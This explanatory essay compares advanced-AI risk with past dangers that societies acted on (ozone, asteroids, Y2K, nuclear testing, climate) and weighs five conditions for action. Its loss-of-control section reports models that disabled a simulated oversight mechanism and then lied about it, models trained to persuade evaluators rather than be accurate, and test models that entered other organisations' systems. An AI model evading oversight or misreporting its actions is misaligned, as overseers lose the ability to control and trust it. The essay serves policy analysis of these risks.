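# How the risk from advanced AI compares with past dangers that societies acted on

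## The comparison and its five conditions

Several times, societies have taken costly action against a danger before it caused its worst harm. Governments phased out the chemicals that destroy ozone, astronomers searched the sky for asteroids, firms repaired the Y2K date fault, and the nuclear powers stopped most of their open-air nuclear tests. Researchers and campaigners now ask whether anything similar could happen with advanced AI, meaning AI at or beyond the level of the strongest systems of late 2026, including systems that would outperform people at nearly all mental work. Mobilization here means sustained, costly effort by governments, firms or the public to reduce a danger. It does not include statements of concern, which AI has already drawn in large numbers.

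### What people fear from advanced AI

In most of the disaster scenarios, either an AI system comes to control people, or a hostile state or criminal group uses AI to attack them, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* (2026).

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Alan Turing predicted something like it in 1951. It could happen because developers train a model on examples and feedback instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully predict what it will learn. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, describes two ways for training to go wrong. Feedback can reward a stand-in for what people want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better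 at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but the answers were no more accurate. A model can also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Researchers call a model misaligned when its goals conflict with the intentions of its developers or users. For misalignment to lead to loss of control, the system would need to be able to evade human oversight, which includes planning over long periods, hiding its actions and surviving attempts to switch it off. It would also need a tendency to use that ability against people's wishes, and people would have to have deployed it where it could do damage, for example with access to cloud computing or a power grid. Some models have shown crude versions of this behaviour in laboratory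 tests. When told to reach a goal "at all costs", they disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done.

Bengio and colleagues judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that the AI systems of that time lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control. That judgment is now dated, because AI agents can complete longer tasks unaided, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models under test had got into other organisations' computer systems.

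Misuse does not require a misaligned AI, because the AI only has to do what a malicious user asks. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, a skill useful for both repairing and attacking software. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use AI in their operations. Many experts worry more about biological misuse. Several developers added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios that researchers say could put humanity at risk* (2026) describes a scenario from the research organisation RAND in which people plan and carry out an attack with AI as their tool, creating a new pathogen in a laboratory and releasing it in several places at once.

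AI already does harm on a smaller scale. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, cites a tally of AI incidents and hazards in the news in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The tally rose from about 2,700 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025, though some of that rise may reflect heavier coverage. Fraud, cyberattacks and fabricated content make up much of the harm. For catastrophic risks, according to the same assessment, there is "limited real-world exposure" and the evidence comes mainly from capability tests and expert judgment, though some actual harm is beginning to emerge. Advanced AI counts as a danger that has not yet happened because nobody has permanently lost control of an AI system and no attacker has used one to start a pandemic.

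Some people doubt that either will happen. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risk, told reporters that the worst scenarios were "sci-fi" that helps AI companies recruit. Other experts think human extinction is plausible. Governments have to decide while experts disagree, and Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" because early rules may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave societies exposed.

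### The five precedents

CFCs, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, were thinning the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985, scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments met in Montreal and signed the agreement under which countries have since phased out CFCs (Center for Humane Technology, *The Crisis That United Humanity*, 2025).

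A large asteroid could devastate a region, or most life on Earth if it were big enough, though such impacts are extremely rare. NASA and other agencies have searched for asteroids that come near the Earth since the 1990s, and in 2022 a NASA spacecraft deliberately hit a small one and changed its orbit.

The Y2K fault was in computer programs that stored the year as two digits and so could misread 2000 as 1900. Firms and governments spent the late 1990s finding and fixing it.

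Open-air nuclear tests spread radioactive fallout around the world during the 1950s and early 1960s. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that limited their tests to underground sites.

Climate change is the example of delayed action. Governments signed a first framework treaty in 1992, but global greenhouse gas emissions kept rising for decades.

Climate change is included as a check on the other four cases, which all ended in action. Anyone who studied only those four could easily mistake a feature they share for a cause of their success. If a condition also held for climate change, it cannot have been enough on its own to produce action.

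### The conditions and how to test them

Susan Solomon, an atmospheric scientist who helped explain the ozone hole, has also explained why people acted on it. Center for Humane Technology's *From Ozone to AI*, a newsletter from an American nonprofit that campaigns on the effects of technology, summarizes her lessons by saying that people act when a crisis feels personal, perceptible and practical. The five conditions combine "personal" and "perceptible" into a vivid signal. They split "practical" into a cheap remedy and something else for industry to sell, because the public and the manufacturers may face quite different costs. They also add concentrated producers and scientific consensus.

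| Condition | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vivid signal | The public can see or picture the harm, or a measurement of it, and connect it to its cause | Specialists can see the danger in their data, or the public sees only lesser harms of a related kind | The case rests on argument and forecast |
| A cheap remedy | A known fix removes most of the danger at a cost far below the likely harm | A fix exists but costs a great deal, or deals with only part of the danger | Nobody has a fix, short of giving up most of the benefits |
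| Concentrated producers | A handful of firms or states could together stop most of the activity | A handful could stop the most dangerous part, but others could replace them within a few years | Thousands of independent actors would have to agree |
| Industry alternatives | The firms that stand to lose can sell a substitute at a similar profit | Substitutes cover some uses, or earn much less | The firms have nothing comparable to sell |
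| Scientific consensus | Nearly all relevant experts agree that the danger is serious and on what causes it | Most agree that the danger is possible and disagree widely about its likelihood or timing | Experts split over whether the danger exists |

A signal can be an indicator or a focusing event. An indicator is a quantity that tracks the danger and that scientists can measure repeatedly, such as the thickness of the ozone layer. A focusing event is a sudden occurrence that draws public and official attention and can make new policy possible. People who work on AI risk often hope for a warning shot, a focusing event that reveals a larger danger while doing limited harm itself.

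The remedy test should consider the cost of removing most of the danger, because a cheap measure can be useless. That presupposes that somebody knows how to remove it. The remedy and the industry alternative are separate conditions, although with CFCs a substitute chemical largely served as both. A ban might cost the public little and still ruin the firms that have to obey it, and those firms will fight it.

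Not every condition applies to every precedent. Asteroids have no producers who could lose from the search for them, so it would be odd to score that case "no" on concentration, as if there were many producers. Scientific consensus is most fairly judged by what experts believed when governments had to choose, since agreement tends to look firmer in hindsight.

The answers also don't add up to a score. Five conditions with three possible answers each allow 243 combinations, and five cases are far too few to show which conditions are necessary, which merely help, and whether strength in one can make up for the lack of another. The conditions are better used to find where AI differs from a past danger, though how much each difference matters still has to be argued.

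### What a historical analogy can and cannot do

Scholars of AI governance look to nuclear history for lessons especially often. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so and sorts them into four problem areas.

Some comparisons concern the early development of a powerful technology. One analysis examines how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, and concludes that rivals would stay close behind the leader in AI too, leaving little time for any safety work put off until the end. Writers on international security and strategy adapt the theory of deterrence, arguing that rival states might hold back from a unilateral bid for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people across almost all mental tasks) because each could sabotage the other's computing centres. Researchers who study international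 institutions ask whether AI needs a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and whether governments could control advanced chips as they control uranium. Proposals for domestic safety regulation draw on the rules for nuclear power stations. One would require AI developers to demonstrate that their work keeps certain risks below a set threshold.

Critics commonly object that a nuclear weapon is a narrow military device, while AI has uses across the whole economy. They add that software is hard to detect, private companies lead its development, it changes fast, and there is no shared view of its risks like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that they weaken the analogy less than critics suppose, because writers mostly use it for purposes that do not require a close match. It gives them a vocabulary for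 thinking about rivalry, and it provides warnings such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy that the Soviet Union saw as a way to lock in American dominance. It also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, since serious people once discussed equally bold ones. Even the differences can be useful. Inspectors can account for uranium far more easily than for software, which has led several authors towards controls on compute, the chips and computing power that AI runs on.

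This seems right, but Hatz included only works that base recommendations for AI on a nuclear case or theory. Her review therefore shows how such writers use the analogy, but not how often their advice would turn out well. She also reports limits that the historians among them admit: nobody can rerun history with a government choosing differently, a single case proves little, and the surviving record may be biased.

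Predicting whether governments will mobilize over AI depends more on likeness than the uses Hatz describes do. A past case can serve as a warning if it resembles AI in one respect, but a forecast requires it to resemble AI in whatever respects made people act, and those are the respects in doubt.

There is also some evidence that the hardest version of the AI problem has no good precedent. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) examined 20 possible cases of people acting a decade or more ahead of a severe threat, with a researcher spending about half an hour on each. It looked for action taken without broad scientific concern, experience of similar problems, or feedback on whether the effort was working. It found no clear example, though six cases seemed worth investigating further. Y2K scored 5.76 out of 10, partly because programmers could fix the fault even if they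 started late. The cases differed from AI most in the feedback available. People preparing for Hurricane Katrina, for instance, could learn from earlier hurricanes.

The scores are one person's rough judgments, and AI Impacts offers two readings of them. Feedback may be more common than people expect, in which case people will get some from AI before it is too late, or AI may be unusual. The incidents of 2026 support the first reading for dangers that show up in small failures. They are less reassuring about a superintelligence that people would have to get right at the first attempt, and all five precedents are weak guides to that danger.

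People who take the comparison seriously disagree about which case fits, and others reject its premise. The main positions are these:

- AI can go the way of ozone, with governments and industry agreeing to limits once the danger feels real and a remedy is within reach.
- AI is closest to nuclear testing, where rival powers restrained themselves by treaty.
- AI is like the asteroid threat, a disaster that public agencies can prepare for before it strikes.
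- AI is like Y2K, a technical fault that engineers can repair if their employers start in time.
- AI will repeat climate change, with warnings piling up while a profitable activity grows.
- AI does not call for this kind of mobilization, because ordinary regulation and gradual adaptation can deal with its harms.

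## The view that AI can be handled like the ozone layer

Ozone is the most hopeful of the five precedents, because governments acted early and the action worked. In September 2025 the Center for Humane Technology invited Susan Solomon onto its podcast to explain how the ozone treaty came about and what it could teach people who fear uncontrollable AI. The Center believes people can change the course of a technology even after it has momentum, and it regards the common assumption that they can't as a dangerous myth. Its example is CFCs, which governments got rid of even though they were useful, profitable and present in almost every kitchen in the rich world.

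In *What past environmental success can teach us about solving the climate crisis*, an MIT News interview about her 2024 book *Solvable*, Solomon applies her three tests (personal, perceptible and practical) to the ozone hole. People could perceive it because the false-colour images were easy to understand, and they took it personally because they were afraid of skin cancer. To meet the practical test, people have to believe that workable solutions exist. Solomon considers science necessary but never enough, since politicians can act only when the public demands it.

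The strongest case for handling AI like the ozone layer starts with how poor the prospects for protecting ozone once looked. In 1974 the danger was still a hypothesis about an invisible gas. Manufacturers called regulation premature and expensive, and any country that acted alone risked losing business to foreign competitors. The AI debate involves similar obstacles. Governments still signed an ozone treaty in 1987, so a poor start does not rule out success. How reassuring this is for AI depends on why governments and manufacturers acted, and that history is more complicated than campaigners suggest.

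### From a hypothesis to a treaty

Chemists at General Motors developed CFCs in the 1920s to replace refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans, air conditioners and insulating foam, and to clean electronic parts. The American chemical company DuPont dominated the business. By the mid-1970s it owned more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a history of the company's strategy written with help from DuPont officials.

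In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured CFCs in the air and worked out that nearly all of the gas ever released was still there. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked what would become of it. Before anyone had observed any loss of ozone, their 1974 paper in *Nature* proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where they break down and release chlorine. The chlorine converts ozone to ordinary oxygen without being used up, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

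American consumers reacted faster than their government. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other companies followed. Oregon banned the sprays, and a national ban took effect in 1978. The sprays were easy to replace because a pump-action bottle does much the same job as an aerosol can. Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries also passed bans, but CFC sprays stayed on sale in Britain and France.

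DuPont fought restrictions on CFCs for about a decade. It joined other companies in putting $3–5 million into academic research on the hypothesis that CFCs damage the ozone layer, and it urged Congress to wait two or three years for the results. It warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people. It also promised to stop making the chemicals if credible research showed a significant threat, which required no change at the time. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 1980 to regulate uses beyond spray cans, DuPont helped set up a lobbying group against the proposal.

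Then the scientific case seemed to weaken. In 1982 and 1983 the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of eventual ozone loss to 2–4%, from estimates of 10–15% or more. The new Reagan administration disliked regulation, the press lost interest, and DuPont stopped funding its search for alternative chemicals. Meanwhile, sales of refrigerators, car air conditioners and foam were growing fast enough to make up for the lost spray cans.

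Scientists had measured ozone at Halley Bay, a British research station in Antarctica, since the 1950s. In 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the October average there had fallen from around 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to around 200 in 1984. A hundred Dobson units correspond to one millimetre of pure ozone at ground-level pressure, so the layer had lost about a third of its three-millimetre thickness. Scientists now define the "hole" as the area with less than 220 units (Kovac, 2026, *The hole in the ozone layer is healing*). Atmospheric models had predicted slow thinning over many decades, and no one had expected a loss this large or this fast.

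Maxwell and Briscoe think the word "hole" had a political effect that no declining trend could have had. The EPA began to argue that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from accumulating. At DuPont, the chemist Joe Steed and the atmospheric scientist Mac McFarland ran their own calculations in the summer of 1986 and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario with growing production. That September the company announced its support for international limits.

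Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, agreeing to halve CFC production and consumption by about the end of the century. DuPont had wanted 20 to 30 years for a full transition, while environmental groups had wanted ten. The company accepted the treaty partly because it feared a stricter American law. Luck also helped. President Reagan, who had twice had skin cancers removed, unexpectedly overruled opponents of the treaty in his own administration. Britain, the leading European opponent, had just finished its term in the presidency of the European Community, so countries that wanted controls led the European side of the talks.

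Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed the treaty in Montreal that day, and it did not reach universal membership until 2009. The Center for Humane Technology makes a common mistake when it writes that representatives of "all 198 UN member nations" came together to sign. There are 198 parties today, including the European Union and a few states outside the UN. The mistake matters for AI because it makes the first step look much harder than it was. A few rich countries accounted for over 80% of CFC consumption, so their agreement was enough at first.

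### What came after the signing

When the treaty was signed, scientists still disagreed about whether industrial chlorine or natural causes had produced the hole. Soon afterward, the crews of research aircraft flying through the Antarctic stratosphere that season reported finding chlorine monoxide, strong evidence that chlorine compounds were destroying the ozone. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, confirmed the link. It also found that ozone over the northern hemisphere, where most people live, had already fallen by 1.7–3%, and by up to 6% in winter.

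Less than a week later, DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs entirely. A company representative told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe doubt that science alone drove the reversal. They argue that DuPont had made the real decision in 1986, when it began to move towards substitutes, and that its managers knew the panel's findings would bring stricter rules anyway. An executive at the British producer ICI was also unimpressed, saying the end of CFCs had been clear for some time.

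Governments tightened the treaty quickly. In London in 1990 they replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they added more chemicals. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty and threatened to stop importing goods those countries made with CFCs. A country that stayed out would therefore gain little by hosting CFC producers.

Developing countries objected that they had not caused the problem, but the treaty would have failed without them because their use of CFCs was growing rapidly. The London meeting created a fund to help pay for their transition. It also promised them access to the new technology, although DuPont and its competitors avoided any obligation to license their patents. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in Kigali in November 2026, members agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, of which $360 million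 is new money. By its count, countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

The ozone layer is recovering slowly, with large swings from year to year. The UN's weather agency, the WMO (2026), ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, and NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of polar winds. NOAA's scientists still expect recovery later this century, and estimate that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

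The UN projects that the ozone layer will fully recover by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to the news site illuminem. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes new research suggesting that space debris and leaks of ozone-destroying chemicals used as raw materials could delay recovery by up to a decade.

Replacing CFCs also caused a new problem, because many of the substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments had to amend the treaty to reduce them, and they were able to do so because they had kept meeting and scientists had kept measuring. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) quotes an estimate that the amendment should avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100.

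### Whether the substitutes came before the rules

Sceptics of the ozone analogy often say that industry already had replacements for CFCs and that the treaty only formalised a change already under way. If they are right, the precedent offers little help with a dangerous technology that has no ready substitute. However, DuPont's motives and the history of the chemistry suggest a more complicated account.

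Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont stood to make money from regulation. The American ban on CFC sprays had left producers with too many factories, and CFC prices had not risen in more than a decade after inflation. The likely substitutes were difficult to make and required hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, which would keep most competitors out. Producers expected to sell them at five to ten times the price of the main CFCs. Buyers could afford that because the coolant is a tiny part of the cost of a refrigerator, but none would pay it while CFCs were on sale, so producers depended on governments to create a market for the substitutes.

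Expected profit explains well why DuPont was willing to accept rules, though this explanation is partly inferred from the company's position, and its managers always maintained that they had followed the science. DuPont also fared worse than the theory might suggest. Electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning, which destroyed the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and then put limits on some of the substitutes.

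Expecting a market for substitutes doesn't show how much of the chemistry was finished. Eugenie Dugoua, an economist at the London School of Economics, set out to measure this in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2023). She listed 14 molecules that experts of the time considered the best candidates to replace CFCs, then searched American patents and a large collection of scientific articles for any of their many names. She found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles. Both counts were low before 1987 and climbed steeply afterwards. The average substitute gained almost 30 extra patents and about 13 extra articles a year.

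A rise like that could just reflect a good decade for chemical research. To rule this out, Dugoua compared the substitutes with hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde, that have similar industrial uses but are unrelated to ozone. She adjusted for differences in the documents' technical subjects, then subtracted the change in patents and articles about the pollutants from the change for the substitutes, a method called difference-in-differences. She estimated that the treaty raised patenting on substitutes by about 400% and scientific articles by about 500%. The increases became statistically significant in 1989 for patents and 1990 for articles, a plausible delay for laboratory work.

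She also tried a synthetic control, which compares the substitutes with a weighted blend of control molecules chosen to resemble them before 1987. The estimates shrank to about 135% for patents and 180% for articles. The two methods agree on the direction of the effect, but their estimates differ too much to rely on any one number.

Dugoua considered whether firms had finished their research earlier and hidden it. If so, they should have rushed to patent it as soon as the treaty made substitutes valuable, before a competitor did. She found that patents rose gradually, with no sudden spike. She also checked whether worried consumers could have driven the research, and found that patents grew about as much for substitutes used in products consumers never see.

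Her design cannot fully separate the treaty's effect from that of other events around 1987. DuPont had changed its position a year before the treaty, and the March 1988 findings, six months after it, made a total ban likely. Both would have affected CFC substitutes but not benzene, so using benzene as a control doesn't remove their effect. Some firms were probably responding more to the ban they expected than to the halving that governments had agreed on. But they were still responding to actual or expected regulation, which is the part of her argument that matters most here.

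Her results fit better with Maxwell and Briscoe's account than it first seems, because DuPont could see a profit in chemicals that it did not yet know how to turn into products. Chemists had known of the substitute molecules for decades, and one was already in large-scale production, but companies still had to find out whether the chemicals were toxic, how to make them cheaply in bulk, and how to adapt millions of existing machines. They had abandoned that work around 1981 because they did not expect regulation soon and the substitutes would have cost several times as much as CFCs.

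### What follows if rules create alternatives

If this reading is right, the lack of a ready substitute is a weaker reason for delay than it seems. In the ozone case, a modest limit came first, followed by research, cheaper alternatives, and then a stricter limit that negotiators could not have obtained at the start. Dugoua describes the treaty as the first move in a repeated game, in which each small but binding cut lowers the expected cost of the next. People who want limits on AI could conclude that a weak binding agreement now is better than a strong one that governments might sign in ten years.

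This worked because trade restrictions made it costly to stay out of the ozone agreement, which made its limits credible, and because the limits applied to all the main competitors at once, so no firm lost ground by investing in substitutes. An AI agreement would need similar features. Chemists also knew roughly where to look. A good substitute had to resemble a CFC but contain less chlorine or none, which narrowed the search to two families of compounds. AI developers have no equally clear description of what a safe replacement for their most capable systems would look like, and an agreement that gave them a reason to search for one couldn't guarantee that it exists.

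### Whether ozone was simply an easy problem

Many economists and lawyers would say that this view draws too much from a lucky case. The economist Scott Barrett's models of environmental treaties imply that countries reach agreement only when cooperation costs them little, and that the treaty then adds little to what they would have done anyway. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the Montreal Protocol suited American manufacturers, who had already started to move to alternatives. Maxwell and Briscoe themselves warn against using ozone as a blueprint for climate change. The cost of giving up CFCs was spread thinly across the many industries that used them, and the large producers could expect to gain, whereas the cost of cutting greenhouse gases falls heavily on particular industries, which have strong reason to resist.

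Dugoua replies that people confuse how the problem looks now with how it looked in 1987. Some reductions were cheap from the start, through recycling and more careful use, but a full phase-out in refrigeration and air conditioning had steeply rising and very uncertain costs. Negotiators agreed on a 50% cut because industry thought it could meet that target if it invested enough in research. She argues that the costs were *expected* to be low, and that the research prompted by the treaty made them low.

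That answers the claim that industry already had a solution ready, but not the rest of the objection. CFCs were a minor ingredient, so a country could give them up and keep its refrigerators, and no government thought its military position depended on them. AI developers would have to restrain the capabilities they are selling, which rival governments also want for themselves.

Solomon also answers that ozone was not a one-off. Her book covers smog, the pesticide DDT, lead in petrol and paint, and the 2016 amendment on greenhouse gases, which together make ozone harder to dismiss as a fluke. But she chose these cases because they were successes, so her comments to MIT News on climate change are more informative. She thinks people already perceive that threat and take it personally, and that the remaining fight is over whether solutions are practical. If so, fear and visibility were not enough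 for climate change, and success may depend heavily on having practical solutions.

### The five conditions in the ozone case

The answers changed a good deal over ten years.

| Condition | 1980 | September 1987 | June 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vivid signal | No: a theory and forecasts | Yes: the Antarctic hole | Yes |
| A cheap remedy | Partly: easy for spray cans, costly elsewhere | Partly: industry expected affordable substitutes within about five years | Yes, for most uses |
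| Concentrated producers | Yes | Yes: fewer than half a dozen large ones | Yes, with smaller makers in poorer countries |
| Industry alternatives | No: no market for dearer substitutes | Partly: large firms expected to profit from substitutes still in development | Yes, for the large firms |
| Scientific consensus | Partly | Partly: the cause of the hole was in dispute | Yes |

Concentration was the only condition that fully held from the start. Anyone scoring ozone in 1980 would have rated its prospects as poor, which is a reason not to read too much into a poor score for AI today. By the time the treaty was signed, the signal was the only other condition that fully held, and the treaty then helped to bring about the cheap remedy and the industry alternatives. The signal was unplanned and came from a small group of scientists who had kept up routine measurements at one Antarctic station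 for almost thirty years and did not expect to find a hole.

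## The view that AI is closest to nuclear testing

Some people think the ozone comparison is too optimistic because many governments believe their military strength will depend on AI. They compare AI to nuclear testing instead. In their view, AI is a contest between two rival powers, and neither will give up a decisive technology just because the other asks. The United States and the Soviet Union were in that position in 1963, yet they signed a treaty ending their nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space. Campaigners had demanded a halt for nine years, and the two countries had just come close to war over Cuba. They argue that if protest and fear led to a limit then, they could lead to one on AI, though probably only a partial one.

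### How fallout became everyone's problem

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The bomb's designers expected a yield of about six megatons, but it was fifteen, roughly a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was fishing outside the zone the Americans had declared dangerous. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Inspectors found radioactive tuna in Japanese markets. Housewives in Tokyo helped start a petition against hydrogen bombs, which gathered about 30 million signatures.

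Strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, made Americans worry about what their families ate and drank. It falls on pasture and, because it behaves chemically like calcium, passes through cows into milk and settles in children's bones and teeth, where it emits radiation for decades. In December 1958 a group of scientists and volunteers in St Louis began asking parents for their children's milk teeth. The physician Louise Reiss directed the survey, which eventually collected about 320,000 teeth. Her first results, published in *Science* in November 1961, showed strontium-90 rising steadily among children born in the early 1950s. Later results showed that children born in 1963 had about fifty times as much as children born in 1950.

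That fiftyfold rise was found too late to have helped cause the treaty, though people often quote it as a cause. Children start losing milk teeth at about six, so nobody could have collected the teeth of children born in 1963 until the end of the decade. In 1963 campaigners had evidence of a smaller rise, measured in their own children's teeth.

Scientists disagreed about how much harm such small doses did. Linus Pauling, who had won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, expected large numbers of birth defects and cancers. Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, compared the risk from worldwide fallout with that of being an ounce overweight. In January 1958 Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing, signed by more than 9,000 scientists from over 40 countries. On 1 November 1961 Women Strike for Peace, a new network of mostly middle-class mothers, demonstrated in about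 60 American cities. The organisers claimed 50,000 participants, which was probably an overestimate.

### From a moratorium to a treaty

The first halt to nuclear testing came without a treaty. The Soviet Union announced one in March 1958, the United States and Britain offered to suspend their own tests that autumn, and by early November all three had stopped. Talks in Geneva on a permanent ban continued without agreement. France tested its first bomb in February 1960, and in May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which led to the collapse of a summit. On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union began testing again. Its new tests included a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever exploded. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later and atmospheric tests the following April. The nuclear powers carried out 178 tests in 1962, more than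 in any other year.

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came closer to nuclear war than at any time before or since. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct communications link, the "hotline". The same month President Kennedy promised not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. On 2 July the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered a ban that left out underground tests. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and finished in ten days. The US Senate approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty by 80 to 19, and it took effect on 10 October. The Nobel committee announced Pauling's Peace Prize the same day.

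### How much the protest mattered

Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later gave Pauling, Women Strike for Peace and the campaign group SANE much of the credit for moving the president towards a treaty. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and one of SANE's founders, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962 and 1963.

The order of events suggests that public protest played a smaller role. Western governments had offered a ban on atmospheric tests alone in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Soviet leaders refused each time. The treaty therefore became possible when Soviet leaders changed their minds, and nobody in Moscow could march against the bomb, although the physicist Andrei Sakharov urged a partial ban from inside the weapons programme. Khrushchev had other reasons to agree, since his scientists had just finished a huge series of tests, he was quarrelling with China, and he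 wanted calmer relations with Washington. Both superpowers also hoped to make it harder for more countries to build bombs.

These explanations are hard to separate because the treaty's terms fit both. Open-air tests spread the fallout that people feared, and they were also the easiest to detect from a distance. The moratorium is better evidence for the power of protest. In 1958 governments stopped testing without agreed inspections and against the wishes of American weapons laboratories, which would be odd if those governments had cared only about military advantage. But Khrushchev resumed testing in 1961 despite worldwide protest, and Kennedy followed. Protest probably made a halt to fallout attractive to politicians, while the rival governments decided when to accept it and which tests to keep.

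Public pressure could play a similar role with AI. Polls suggest public support for limits in the United States and Britain, though data from most countries are sparse (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). Pressure in those two countries would not by itself move the Chinese government, but it may have its own reasons to act, since China's spy chief has warned that AI threatens the Communist Party's rule.

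### Why the treaty allowed underground tests

An atmospheric test leaves radioactive debris that aircraft can collect thousands of kilometres away. In 1963, seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so somebody had to visit the site to settle a doubtful case. This made verification (checking that the other parties are keeping an agreement) the main obstacle to a complete ban.

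The dispute was mainly over how many inspections to allow each year. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that Khrushchev offered three and Washington asked for seven. Each figure reflected how much doubt a government would accept and how much access it would give to possible spies, rather than any finding from seismology. Khrushchev believed American negotiators had already hinted that a few inspections would be enough, and he felt cheated when Washington wanted more. Kennedy needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate, where opponents thought even seven were too few. The two sides also disagreed over how inspectors would work and what the treaty should say. Leaving underground tests out of the treaty removed the need for inspectors and so ended the dispute.

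The treaty also left the weapons programmes largely intact. American military chiefs supported it on condition that underground testing continued vigorously. Most of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place after the treaty, nearly all underground. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The world's arsenals grew from roughly 33,000 warheads in 1963 to about 70,000 in 1986.

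Fallout dropped sharply, and public interest in the bomb dropped with it. Governments signed a limit on the size of underground tests in 1974, but it did not take effect until 1990. A complete ban opened for signature in 1996 but has never come into force. This record is a reason to doubt that a weak AI agreement would grow into a strong one, although governments tightened the ozone treaty far faster.

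Governments could strike the same kind of bargain over AI by banning the release of models above some level of capability. Outsiders could check compliance because releases are public. But developers would go on training stronger models in private, so the risk of losing control of a model inside a laboratory would keep growing even as the public saw fewer dangerous products.

### What advocates of an AI treaty take from the record

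Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, wants more than a partial limit. His *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urges governments to act without waiting for another warning shot. His earlier plan with Akash Wasil would cap the compute that anyone in the world may use to train a model, and would create an international institution to oversee advanced AI. Among nuclear proposals, it most resembles the failed Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. The test ban partly supports Miotti, because rival powers accepted a legal limit on a technology they valued. But they did so nine years after the Bravo test and only after the Cuban missile crisis, so the ban is poor evidence that governments will act before something frightens them.

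The organisers of a new initiative on "anticipatory" arms control also want early action, calling on governments, AI firms and security experts to shape AI together before today's choices limit later ones (Arms Control Association, *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, 2026).

Finke thinks fear made intrusive agreements possible. Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban crisis would end in nuclear war at one in three or higher. Governments that took the danger so seriously later accepted international inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they might otherwise have rejected as expensive and a threat to their sovereignty. Finke assumes that countries negotiating over AI would be about as worried as leaders were about nuclear war in the 1960s. Much of his argument depends on that assumption, and the American president's public statements don't yet support it.

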